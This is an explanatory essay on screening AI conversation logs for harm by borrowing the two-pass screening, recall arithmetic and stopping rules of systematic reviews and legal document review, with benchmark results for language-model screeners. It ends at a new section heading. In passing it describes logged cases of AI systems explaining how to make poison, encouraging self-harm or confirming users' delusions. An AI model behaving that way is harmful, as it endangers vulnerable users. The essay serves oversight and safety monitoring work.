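# Screening AI Conversation Logs for Harm with the Two-Pass Method of Systematic Reviews

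## How systematic reviews screen in two passes

In a systematic review, researchers look for all the existing studies on one clearly stated question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combine the findings using methods they chose before they began. Doctors give such reviews more weight than any single trial when they decide how to treat a disease, so a review that misses relevant trials can do harm. Relevant trials are easy to miss because a database search broad enough to catch them all also returns thousands of irrelevant studies. Reviewers therefore screen the results in two passes. They first read titles and abstracts quickly to discard whatever is plainly irrelevant, then read the full text of the remaining studies slowly to decide which to include.

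Lawyers face the same task when a lawsuit obliges a company to hand over every relevant document from a mass of emails and files. They call it eDiscovery, and Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, point to a large literature on using machine learning for it. Companies that run AI systems now have a similar problem. Each keeps a log, the stored record of its system's conversations or actions, which may include conversations in which the system explained how to make a poison or encouraged a user to self-harm. A transcript is the record of one conversation, or of one run of an AI agent working through a task, with the turns of both user and model. Nobody can read a million transcripts, so companies and researchers run a quick screen over the log and then examine what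 it flags more closely. How well the reviewers' method works on these logs depends on details of how it works in systematic reviews.

### From a question to a short list

*Selecting studies* (2022), from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces and sets standards for medical reviews, divides a review into ten steps. Reviewers write their eligibility criteria in the second step, before they search for studies, and apply them in the fifth. If they wrote the criteria after seeing the studies, they could choose criteria that favour the studies they like.

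*Eligibility screening in evidence synthesis of environmental management topics* (Frampton, Livoreil and Petrokofsky, 2017) gives an example from a review of a Chinese programme that subsidised the conversion of cropland to forest. The reviewers wanted studies that compared enrolled land or households with those outside the programme, or with the time before it. They excluded studies that only projected future effects. A study has to meet every criterion, so a reader can reject it at the first one it fails.

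*Acute responses and chronic effects of blood flow restriction training* reviews what exercise with restricted blood flow does to bone. The reviewers searched nine databases and found 1,679 records, about half of them duplicates, which left 838 titles and abstracts to screen. They read 89 reports in full and included 22. Reviews often keep a much smaller share. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) reused three finished reviews as test material. In the largest, on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, reviewers had narrowed 21,116 records to 322 after screening the abstracts and to 25 after reading the full texts.

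Cochrane has reviewers judge from the abstract whether a record *could* meet all the criteria, and from the full text whether it *does*. An abstract may leave out who took part in a trial or what the researchers measured, but the full paper usually includes this information.

Selecting studies takes judgement, and one person's judgement can be careless or biased. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* therefore requires at least two people to decide whether each study is eligible, without knowing each other's decisions. Having two people do the initial screen of abstracts is only "desirable". The team must also agree in advance how to resolve disagreements. PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews, requires authors to state whether the screeners worked independently. The EQUATOR Network's *8. Selection Process* explains that having only one person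 screen each record saves time but raises the risk of missing something.

When two reviewers disagree, they usually discuss it and call in a third if they still can't agree. In *A systematic review of the Nexus between campus green spaces*, which covers green space and mental well-being at Chinese universities, the two reviewers disagreed 27 times over titles and abstracts and 11 times over full texts. They needed the third reviewer for six of those disagreements.

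High overall agreement between screeners can hide substantial disagreement about which articles to include. Frampton and colleagues construct an example in which two people screen 8,000 articles and agree on 99.4% of them. Nearly all the agreement is about obviously irrelevant articles. Of the 60 articles that one screener included, the other excluded 18. Overall agreement becomes less informative as the items being sought become rarer, and harmful transcripts may be much rarer than relevant abstracts.

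### Why the first pass leans towards inclusion

If a reviewer wrongly keeps an abstract, someone spends time fetching and reading the paper before excluding it in the second pass. The second pass can't correct a wrongly discarded abstract, because nobody reads the paper. Reviewers therefore err on the side of keeping abstracts in the first pass. Frampton and colleagues advise sending every doubtful article on to the next step.

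People who use a large language model for the first pass also bias it towards inclusion. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) tried prompts with increasing degrees of bias towards inclusion. They also counted error messages and gibberish as "include", because a wrongly excluded record is "permanently lost". In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer "maybe" when an abstract gave too little information, and they kept those studies. The model let through 96 studies too many but caught all 13 that the human reviewers finally selected, which is the right trade-off for a first pass.

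Wrongly excluded studies can sometimes be recovered. In *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022) found only one case of complete recovery. Two-person screening had excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because their titles and abstracts were uninformative, and the reviewers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies they had kept. Affengruber and colleagues rate that case's risk of bias as high. The method also depends on researchers citing one another, and a harmful transcript has no reference list. Other conversations from the same account might serve as a weak substitute, but an isolated transcript that the screen discards is very likely lost.

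### What the numbers mean

Suppose a team has 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant (Case A). The *prevalence*, the share of the collection that is relevant, is 2%. The first pass flags 95 of the 100 relevant abstracts, so its *recall*, which medical researchers also call sensitivity, is 95%. It also wrongly flags 980 of the 4,900 irrelevant abstracts, a *false positive rate* of 20%. The team now has 1,075 papers to read in full, and 95 of them are relevant. The *precision* of the pass, the share of flagged papers that are relevant, is therefore just under 9%. Reviewers generally accept precision this low because the first pass has cut the full-text reading by nearly four fifths and lost five relevant studies.

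Another measure, *elusion*, is easy to misread. It is the share of discarded items that were relevant. The team discarded 3,925 abstracts, five of them relevant, so elusion is about 0.13%. But the team missed 5% of the relevant studies, a share roughly forty times as large.

The gap appears in real reviews. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers from Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform screened 10,198 records and discarded 9,503. They kept 109 of the 123 studies that the review team judged eligible, missing 11%. Only about 0.15% of the discarded records were eligible, a figure that on its own could make a mediocre screen seem almost flawless.

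In a live review, unlike in these examples, nobody knows how many relevant items there are. Callaghan and colleagues point out that this number, the denominator of recall, stays uncertain until someone has screened every record, which is the work people hope to avoid. Reviewers use ranking software and rules for when to stop reading to manage that uncertainty. Precision is far easier to measure because the team only has to check the items that the screen flagged, so a team can know its screen's precision quite well and have little idea of its recall.

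Even when people read every record, which ones count as relevant depends on someone's judgement. Researchers call the judgement they treat as correct the *reference standard*, and changing it can change a score considerably. Sciurti and colleagues scored small language models against human decisions on abstracts, then against human decisions on full texts. In the bacteria review, Google's Gemma 2 9B kept about 90% of the 322 records that people had passed at the abstract stage. At a slightly stricter setting, it still kept all 25 that people included after reading the full text. Most of its apparent misses were therefore records that the human reviewers later rejected.

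Precision also depends heavily on prevalence, even when the screen stays the same. Sanghera and colleagues first tested their models on 800 abstracts, of which about a third were eligible. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since replaced, kept every eligible abstract with a precision of 0.458. They then ran it on the complete search results, nearly 120,000 records that included the same few hundred eligible ones. Recall was still perfect and the false positive rate was slightly lower, but precision fell to 0.004. A screen that seems adequate on a balanced test set can therefore return mostly false alarms on the real collection.

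### Deciding in parallel and in series

Two readers can combine their decisions *in parallel*, where an item goes forward if either reader includes it, or *in series*, where it goes forward only if both do. Parallel decisions raise recall, because an item is lost only if both readers overlook it, but they usually lower precision, because a false alarm from either reader sends an item forward. Series decisions lower recall and usually raise precision.

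Suppose two readers screen the abstracts in Case A, each with 95% recall and a 20% false positive rate, and their mistakes are unrelated. In parallel, where a flag from either reader is enough, they miss 0.25% of the relevant abstracts (0.05 × 0.05) but wrongly flag 36% of the irrelevant ones, or 1,764. In series, where both readers must flag an abstract, they wrongly flag 4%, or 196, but their recall drops to about 90%.

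Affengruber and colleagues report the results of a randomised trial in which single reviewers caught 86.6% of relevant studies and pairs caught 97.5%. If a study is lost only when both readers miss it, and they miss studies independently, a pair should catch 98.2%. The trial's figure is slightly lower, as one would expect if some abstracts are hard for everybody. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 95.1% to 98.8%, so the trial can't show whether readers' mistakes are independent.

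Results with language models match the arithmetic. On the 800 abstracts, Sanghera and colleagues found 66 combinations with perfect recall. All were parallel, and each paired a model with either a person or another model. The best pair of models in series reached 99.6% recall.

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) uses a mixed rule. Abstracts are included or excluded automatically only when three models from different companies all agree, and people decide the rest. The models agreed on about four abstracts in five. On one set of 471 abstracts, majority decisions had a precision of 0.78, and unanimous decisions had a precision of 0.92. The comparison somewhat favors unanimity, because the second score leaves out the 69 abstracts on which the models disagreed, which were presumably harder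 to judge. The rule is still a sensible way to decide which abstracts people should review.

The two passes of a review run in series, so an item has to survive both, whatever rule the readers follow within each pass. The second pass improves precision, but it cannot raise recall and may lower it.

### A million transcripts

Frampton and colleagues estimate that a screener needs an hour or more for 20 abstracts. At that speed, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to screen a million transcripts, and many transcripts are longer than an abstract. The first pass over a log therefore uses software, such as a small classifier or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model prompted to classify or grade a text.

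Suppose 1,000 of the million transcripts are harmful (Case B), a prevalence of 0.1%. The first pass has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. The second has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Left after the first pass | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Left after the second pass | 855 | about 500 | about 63% |

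The first pass here has a false positive rate a quarter of that in Case A, but its precision is much worse because harm is much rarer in the log than relevance was among the abstracts. Elusion after the first pass is 50 in 949,100, or about one in 19,000, so low that only a very large random sample of the discards could measure it precisely. *End-to-end recall*, the share of all harmful transcripts that survive both passes, is 85.5%. Of the 145 harmful transcripts lost, the crude first pass loses 50 and the careful second pass loses 95.

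The final precision follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the prevalence, *R* the share of harmful transcripts that survive both passes and *F* the share of harmless ones that do. Then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

In Case B, *R* is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and *F* is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which gives the 63% precision. If only 100 of the million transcripts were harmful, the same two passes would have a precision of about 15%.

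Both multiplications are correct if the second pass has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on the transcripts it receives from the first pass. If those rates were measured on a general mix of transcripts, multiplying them assumes that the two passes err independently. For recall, this assumption hardly matters. Suppose the second pass would miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts if it read them all. The two passes together would catch 900 if those 100 included all 50 that the first pass missed, and 850 if the two sets of misses didn't overlap, compared with 855 if the errors were independent.

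A second pass with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 9,990 transcripts if it covered the entire log. If its errors were independent of the first pass's, only about 500 of those would be among the transcripts the first pass flagged. But if the first pass wrongly flags a harmless transcript, such as a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about lethal doses, the second may well flag it too. In the extreme case, all 9,990 would be among the transcripts the first pass flagged, and precision would fall from 63% to about 8%. Precision would fall to about a quarter even if the second pass wrongly confirmed only 5% of the harmless transcripts it received. Systematic reviewers have some protection against repeating errors because they read the full paper in the second pass after reading only the abstract in the first, whereas the second pass over a log may just reread the same transcript.

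People who work with logs can respond to numbers like these in at least three ways. They can screen the whole log broadly and then check whatever is flagged, as systematic reviewers do. They can closely read a random sample to estimate how common harm is, without trying to find every harmful transcript. Or they can act only on flags that are almost certain to be right and accept that they will miss a good deal of harm. These positions are reconstructed from designs that companies and researchers have published, not from an explicit debate.

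## How document review reaches high recall and decides when to stop

In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of lawyers who were defending a company in a large lawsuit and had about 40,000 documents to search. The lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and they had the searches revised until they believed they had done so. Blair and Maron then had the lawyers judge random samples of the documents that the searches had not returned. On average, the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

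The lawyers could not tell from the documents they received that the searches had missed so many others. Almost four fifths of those they received were relevant, so precision, the only measure they could check, was high. Many of the missing documents described the same events in other words. For instance, people who feared blame for an accident wrote of an "unfortunate situation". The 20% recall estimate may even be too high, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents.

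Researchers have since built software that finds relevant documents a searcher wouldn't think to ask for, and devised rules for deciding when a team has found enough.

### Continuous active learning

In technology-assisted review, software learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the documents they read next. The usual method is continuous active learning, which Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out as a loop:

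1. Reviewers supply a few labelled "seed" documents, at least one relevant and one irrelevant. A written description of the topic can stand in for the relevant one.
2. The software trains a classifier on all the labelled documents.
3. The classifier scores every unread document, and the software ranks them by score.
4. A person reads the batch at the top of the ranking and labels each document relevant or irrelevant.
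5. The new labels join the training data, and the loop returns to step 2 until a stopping rule is met or nothing is left to read.

The best-known version is AutoTAR, by Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman. It starts with small batches of documents and increases the batch size by about a tenth each time. During training, it also treats a few randomly chosen unread documents as irrelevant, an assumption that is nearly always correct when relevant documents are rare.

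The ranking saves a great deal of reading. Bron and colleagues simulated reviews on 94 datasets in which people had already labelled every document. With AutoTAR, a reader reached 95% recall after reading 22% of the documents on average, and 100% after reading 42%. Finding the last 5% of the relevant documents therefore took almost as much reading as finding all the others. These figures assume that the reader stops as soon as the target is reached, but nobody can tell when that happens in a live review.

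The loop doesn't fully solve the problem that Blair and Maron found. Because the classifier scores documents by how similar they are to those already marked relevant, a relevant document with unusual wording can rank near the bottom. Some designs therefore mix in documents chosen at random.

Lawyers use the loop in two ways, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) calls one-phase and two-phase workflows. In a one-phase review, the same team repeats the loop until it stops, and the software only sets the reading order. In a two-phase review, the team stops training early and uses the final classifier to select a large set of documents, which a second and often cheaper team then reads. The two-phase workflow is closer to screening AI logs, because the classifier discards some documents unread and people check the ones it keeps.

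The workflows also differ in whether a team can afford to measure recall. A two-phase review can recover the cost through its cheaper second team, but a single investigator looking for key evidence usually can't. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents. This is the worst case, when true recall is near 50%. At 95% recall, about 73 relevant documents would be enough, but at Case B's 0.1% prevalence, finding them would still mean reading about 73,000 transcripts.

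### Simple stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to quit after a run of irrelevant documents, often 50. A long run is a sign of low elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant), but not of high recall. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary reviews, each with 2% of its unread documents relevant. The review with more unread documents has missed more relevant documents, although the run would look the same in both.

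Callaghan and colleagues then simulated the rule on 21 finished reviews, with a target of 95% recall. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target in 39% of simulations. In the worst 5% of simulations, recall was 53% or lower. Waiting for more irrelevant documents in a row is safer. In Bron and colleagues' simulations, stopping after 200 reached 95% recall 89% of the time, though they also used a better ranking method and left out very small datasets. The right number depends on the collection, and reviewers only learn it once they have read everything.

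The "2399 rule" takes its number from a sample size that early legal reviewers often used to estimate elusion. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. Researchers later tested a rule under which reviewers stop after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. The original calculation does not show when a ranked review has reached high recall, and the rule never takes effect in a collection of fewer than 2,399 documents.

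Cormack and Grossman's *knee method* uses the shape of the search itself. If reviewers plot the relevant documents found against the documents read, the curve usually climbs steeply and then bends. Let Rel(*s*) be the number of relevant documents among the first *s* read, and let *i* be the position of the bend. The method compares the rate of discovery before the bend with the rate after it:

ρ = [Rel(*i*) / *i*] ÷ [(Rel(*s*) − Rel(*i*) + 1) / (*s* − *i*)].

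Reviewers stop when ρ reaches 156 − min(Rel(*s*), 150) and they have read at least 1,000 documents. The rate has to drop by a factor of 136 if they have found only 20 relevant documents, but a sixfold drop is enough once they have found 150. Cormack and Grossman designed the method for a recall of 70%, and it works poorly on collections with few relevant documents. In Bron and colleagues' simulations, the method took effect in only about a third of runs.

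Other rules have no recall target and end the review when finding the next relevant document would cost too much. Courts can accept these rules because they expect the effort to be proportionate to the case.

### Rules that aim at a recall target

Estimating the number of relevant documents from a random sample can be an unreliable way to decide when to stop. Reviewers using this method stop once they have found 95% of the estimated total. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen consider a case where 500 of 20,000 documents are relevant and the reviewers sample 1,000. In 48% of cases, the reviewers underestimate the total and stop before they reach 95% recall. In another 29%, they overestimate it so much that 95% of their estimate is more than 500, so they read the whole collection. They meet the target and save work in only 23% of cases.

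Cormack and Grossman's *target method* lets reviewers decide when to stop without estimating the total number of relevant documents. Reviewers read at random until they have found ten relevant documents and then hide those ten from the software. They start again with a ranked review and stop when it has turned up all ten. If the ranked review had found less than 70% of the relevant documents by then, the chance that all ten were among them would be below 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In Bron and colleagues' simulations, the method reached 70% recall in 97% of runs, as expected. A higher target requires much more reading. By the same reasoning, 95% recall with 95% confidence would take 59 hidden documents, and if one document in a thousand is relevant, a team would have to read about 59,000 at random to find them.

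Callaghan and Müller-Hansen instead have reviewers assume that they have missed the target and keep reading until the evidence rules this out. At some point the reviewers stop following the ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. Let *r* be the number of relevant documents they had found before the switch, and *N* the number still unread at that moment. Since then they have read *n* documents at random and found *k* relevant ones. If recall is still below the target τ, the *N* documents must have included at least

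*K* = ⌊(*r* + *k*)/τ − *r* + 1⌋

relevant ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. The chance of finding only *k* or fewer, if there really were *K*, follows from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

*p* = P(*X* ≤ *k*), where *X* ~ Hypergeometric(*N*, *K*, *n*).

The reviewers stop when *p* falls below 0.05.

One of the test datasets, from a computer science review, has 5,999 papers, of which 47 are relevant. When the ranking had turned up 45 of them, recall was 96% and 5,029 papers were unread. Reviewers in a live review wouldn't know that only two were left. For a target of 95%, *K* = ⌊45/0.95 − 45 + 1⌋ = 3, so they would have to rule out that three or more of the 5,029 papers were relevant. If they read *n* papers at random and find nothing, *p* is roughly (1 − *n*/5,029)³, which drops below 0.05 when *n* reaches about 3,180. They would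 have to read nearly two thirds of the remaining papers to confirm that they had already met their target. They would probably have to read more, because two relevant papers do remain and finding either one raises *K*. The total would be about 3,800 papers if they found one and about 4,100 if they found both.

The proof requires checking fewer documents when the collection contains more relevant ones. In a dataset on proton beam therapy with 240 relevant papers, the reviewers had to rule out 13 or more relevant papers among 3,369. Checking about 700 of those at random would be enough if none proved relevant.

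Across the 21 datasets, the random-order version saved 15% of the reading on average and missed the target in about 3% of runs. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also tried a version that keeps to the ranked order and treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample. Those documents should be at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, so any error from this assumption should make reviewers stop later than necessary. This version saved 17% and missed the target in about 1% of runs. In both versions, a poor classifier makes reviewers read more but does not lower their recall. Reviewers repeat the test after every document, which in principle gives them more chances to stop too early, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen make no formal correction for this.

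### Estimating what is left from what has been found

Bron and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a survey has seen most of its animals only once, there are probably many more that it hasn't seen at all. If it has seen most of them repeatedly, it has probably missed few. In their version the surveyors are four different classifiers and a random picker, each of which proposes documents for a person to read. Let *n* be the number of relevant documents found so far, *f*₁ the number that exactly one of the five proposed, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two proposed. The estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, puts the total number of relevant documents at

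*n* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

In the worked example, 120 of 2,481 documents are relevant. After 500 decisions, a simulated reader had found 92 of them, of which 40 had been proposed once and 33 twice. The estimated total number of relevant documents is 92 + 40²/66, or about 116, with a 95% confidence interval from 103 to 145. Estimated recall is then 79%, close to the true 77%. A cautious team would use the upper end of the interval, which gives a recall of 63%, and keep reading.

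The estimate tends to be too low when some documents are much harder to find than others. A relevant document that all four classifiers rank near the bottom adds to neither *f*₁ nor *f*₂, so only the random picker protects against a blind spot they all share.

Other methods extrapolate from the ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, treat relevant documents as random events that become less frequent further down the list, much as a statistician might model calls arriving at an exchange late in the evening. Reviewers read the top of the ranking, and the software fits a falling curve to the rate at which relevant documents appeared. One choice of curve is λ(*x*) = *ae*^(*bx*), where *x* is the position in the ranking and *b* is negative. The expected number of relevant documents between positions *i* and *j* is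 then the area under the curve,

Λ = (*a*/*b*)(*e*^(*bj*) − *e*^(*bi*)),

and the chance of exactly *m* is Λ^*m* *e*^(−Λ) / *m*!, the Poisson formula. The software takes a cautiously high estimate of what remains, adds it to what the reviewers have found, and recommends stopping if they have reached the target share of that total.

The predicted number of relevant documents depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's example, a constant rate of one relevant document in 20 predicts 4.5 between positions 10 and 100, while a rate that falls with the square of the position predicts 0.09. They therefore fit a curve only after reviewers have found enough relevant documents, typically 10 or 20, and reject it if it fits badly. They report that the method reaches the desired recall in most cases without excessive reading. But the fit can be checked only against the part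 of the ranking that people have read. A cluster of relevant documents with unfamiliar wording far down the list would make the prediction too low, and the check would not detect it.

Yang and colleagues estimate recall from the classifier's probability that each document is relevant. They add up the probabilities for the documents read and divide by the total for the whole collection. This requires no extra reading, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the documents scored at 0.3 are relevant. Yang and colleagues found that the method met a range of recall targets well. In Bron and colleagues' simulations, however, it greatly overestimated how many relevant documents remained, and the cautious version never triggered a stop at a 95% recall target.

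Those simulations allow a direct comparison of several rules.

| Stopping rule | Share of documents read | Average recall | Runs reaching 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98.1% | 89% |
| Half the collection | 53% | 99.0% | 95% |
| Chao's estimator, cautious version, 95% target | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| Hypergeometric test without random reading, 95% target | 82% | 99.9% | 100% |

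The hypergeometric test is the only one of the four that never missed, and it takes about twice as much reading as the two that need the least. More surprisingly, the crude run of 200 did better than Chao's estimator with almost the same amount of reading. This is partly because Bron and colleagues applied the crude rule to AutoTAR's ranking, which is more efficient than the mixed ranking their estimator needs. The crude rule still doesn't estimate the recall a team has reached, and its record on 94 datasets doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next one.

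### Why many rules remain poorly tested

Researchers who invent a stopping rule usually test it themselves, on finished reviews they have selected. In a 2024 commentary, Callaghan and colleagues warn that a rule may look reliable only because its designers tuned it to those datasets, or to one classifier and its settings. Different teams also report different measures, which makes their rules hard to compare, and nobody had yet done a comprehensive independent test. Many papers don't address how to decide when to stop, and instead report how much reading a ranking would have saved if reviewers had stopped at the ideal moment. The researchers could identify that moment only because they had all the labels.

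Callaghan and colleagues propose three requirements for a stopping rule. It should let users set their own recall target and give a level of confidence that they have reached it. It should also have no settings that users can choose well only if they already know the outcome, such as the length of a run of irrelevant documents. A rule that promises 95% confidence should stop too early in no more than 5% of trials, ideally for every combination of dataset, classifier and target. A rule that reaches the target in only 70% of trials falls well short of this standard, even if its average recall is high.

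The use of screening tools has grown faster than the evidence on when to stop screening. In January 2024 one catalogue listed 46 tools, many of which ranked records by predicted relevance. Some had no stopping rule, and others recommended simple heuristics. The Cochrane handbook of the time described ranking but didn't recommend stopping early, and it didn't explain how to tell a sound stopping rule from an arbitrary one.

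Even a perfectly tested stopping rule depends on the reader's decisions being correct. If the reader marks a relevant document at the top of the ranking as irrelevant, no calculation about the unread documents will recover it, and the wrong label also goes into the classifier's training data. The recall of the whole process therefore depends on how well the reader, whether a person or a language model, judges each document.

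### How well language models screen

A language model can read every abstract in a collection, so a team that uses one has to choose how readily the model includes an abstract, rather than when to stop reading. The team is just as uncertain about the resulting recall as it would be with a stopping point.

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, prioritized recall in their prompts. They refined the instructions using five papers, two eligible and three ineligible, from each of five reviews by their own department in Bangkok. The model had to consider each criterion in turn and reject a paper only if the abstract clearly contradicted one. If the abstract didn't give the information needed to judge a criterion, the model was to assume the full paper might meet it.

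Two of the three models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1, each had a recall of 90% to 100% across the five reviews. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with the same kind of prompt, had a recall of 77% to 89%. Of the 181 eligible papers in all five reviews, Gemini missed 2, Llama missed 5 and Qwen missed 33. Gemini and Llama also cut the number of papers left to read by 62% to 97%. These are all older models, released between July 2024 and February 2025.

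The leniency also lets irrelevant papers through. Llama, for example, kept a study of rodents on the grounds that it might offer insights about humans. Looareesuwan and colleagues also tested the second pass by giving each model the full papers, and Gemini's recall was 83% to 100%. To score each stage separately, they put the papers missed at the first stage back into the pile, whereas a real pipeline would lose papers at both stages.

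A 2025 meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, cited in *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026), pooled 15 screening models and found a recall of 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.92. A typical model in the analysis therefore missed about one relevant paper in five.

Kataoka and colleagues got better results in their own tests. They ran ten models, most of them inexpensive, on 1,993 records from a review of animal studies of depression and told the models to include a paper when in doubt. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest recall, 96.1%, and the others ranged from 85.0% to 94.6%. On five reviews about sepsis and related conditions, Gemini 3.0 Flash's recall was 94% to 100%, and it missed 4 of 259 relevant papers. Screening all 16,645 records in the five reviews cost about $23.

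Newer models didn't improve recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the latest models that Kataoka and colleagues had tested by September 2026, kept only 88.9% of the relevant papers on depression, although its precision was 72%, against 53% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. When they let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reason for longer, its recall fell from 92.9% to 91.4% and its precision rose from 49% to 64%. The newer models seem to exclude papers more readily, even when told not to. The cut-off explains much of the loss. Each model gave every paper a probability of inclusion, and the researchers normally kept papers scored at 0.5 or above. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.05 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, its recall rose to 97.5%, with a precision of 39%. A team that upgrades its model but keeps the same cut-off could therefore lose recall without noticing.

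Progress has also been slow in software engineering. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight new models with seven older ones on a benchmark built from finished reviews. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesses. The average rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. The coefficient combines misses and false alarms, so it can't be converted into recall. But in the team's earlier tests on the same benchmark, no model achieved high recall with reasonable precision, and the small improvement since then gives little reason to think this has changed.

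### Human screeners make mistakes too

These figures mean little without a human baseline. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, August 2026) compared people and language models on the same 1,131 records. The review was about the social meaning of gaze, so a paper could use eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant. The review's leader screened all the records alone, four trained student assistants divided them among themselves, and the researchers made seven runs with language models.

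The team confirmed 316 papers as eligible. The leader, the students and two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each kept between 82% and 83% of these papers, and each sent 42% to 45% of all records for full reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 kept slightly more of the eligible papers, 83.9%, but sent 57% of all records for full reading.

True recall was probably lower for everyone, because the team could confirm a paper as eligible only if a screener had passed it on and someone had obtained the full text. The team didn't pursue 209 records and couldn't find 63 papers. The count also puts some models at a disadvantage, because their runs didn't influence which papers the team fetched. If one of those runs was the only screener to keep an eligible paper, it got no credit.

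The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and had nearly identical recall, but they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Keeping every paper that either run included would have raised recall to about 87%. Repeating a run therefore gives some of the benefit of a second reader, but far less than a second person gave in the randomised trial that Affengruber and colleagues describe.

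| Screener | Material | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Randomised trial of screening | 86.6% | Affengruber and colleagues |
| Two people | Same trial | 97.5% | Affengruber and colleagues |
| Review leader, or a team of students | Social meaning of gaze | 82–83% | Figalová and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, two runs | Social meaning of gaze | 82–83% | Figalová and colleagues |
| Ten models | Animal studies of depression | 85–96% | Kataoka and colleagues |
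| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Five reviews on sepsis and related conditions | 94–100% | Kataoka and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Five medical reviews | 90–100% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |

A good model with a prompt written for recall can probably match one careful person, and it may do better on well-defined medical questions. The evidence that it can match two people is weaker. Only the gaze review tested people and models on the same records, and they performed equally well. The other studies score models against human decisions, so a paper that the human reviewers missed doesn't count as relevant. If the model also misses it, its recall doesn't drop, and if the model finds it, that counts as a false alarm.

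### Why recall varies so much between reviews

Huotala and colleagues found larger differences between reviews than between models. They cite a 2026 test by Shameem and colleagues in which the same model, GPT-4o, had recall of 55%, 50%, 100% and 72% on four software engineering reviews.

One likely cause is the review question. Screeners can usually tell from an abstract whether a study gave a drug to human patients, but it is much harder to tell whether a study treats gaze as socially meaningful, and the people who screened for that missed about as much as the models did. Some criteria can't be judged from an abstract at all. Better wording has limited benefit. When Huotala and colleagues refined the criteria in their benchmark, recall improved only slightly.

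Chance also affects measured recall. One of the Bangkok reviews had only 18 eligible papers in its test set, so each miss would have lowered recall by more than five percentage points. Gemini found all 18, but the confidence interval for its recall extends down to 77%. A model could have excellent recall on one small review and mediocre recall on the next, even if it screens both equally well.

Small choices in the set-up also affect recall. In the gaze review, models kept fewer eligible papers when they received all the records at once than when they worked through separate files. Huotala and colleagues describe a study by Józwiak and colleagues of 100 papers on which models had disagreed. Improving the prompts raised recall by 4% to 37%, depending on the model.

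A published recall figure therefore applies only to the model, prompt, cut-off and question it was measured with. A team that changes any of these needs to measure recall again on its own collection. For a conversation log, this means reading a control sample, which is a random selection of the transcripts that the screen discarded.

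## The case for screening logs widely and then verifying

Someone who reads randomly chosen conversations from a log spends nearly all their time on harmless ones. If a chatbot confirms a user's delusions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a psychiatrist who reads a thousand will most likely find one case or none. A cheap model can first filter out conversations about recipes, homework and code, so that the psychiatrist, or a more capable model, reads a much smaller set in which such cases are far more common.

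A company may also need the cases themselves, not just an estimate of their number. It can't help a user it hasn't identified, and it can't correct a pattern of behaviour after seeing only one or two examples. This is a reason to screen the whole log, as generously as reviewers screen abstracts, since a wrongly discarded transcript is lost for good. The second pass makes generous screening practical, because a flag leads only to a closer look and not to a blocked reply or a closed account.

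### A study of 1.5 million conversations

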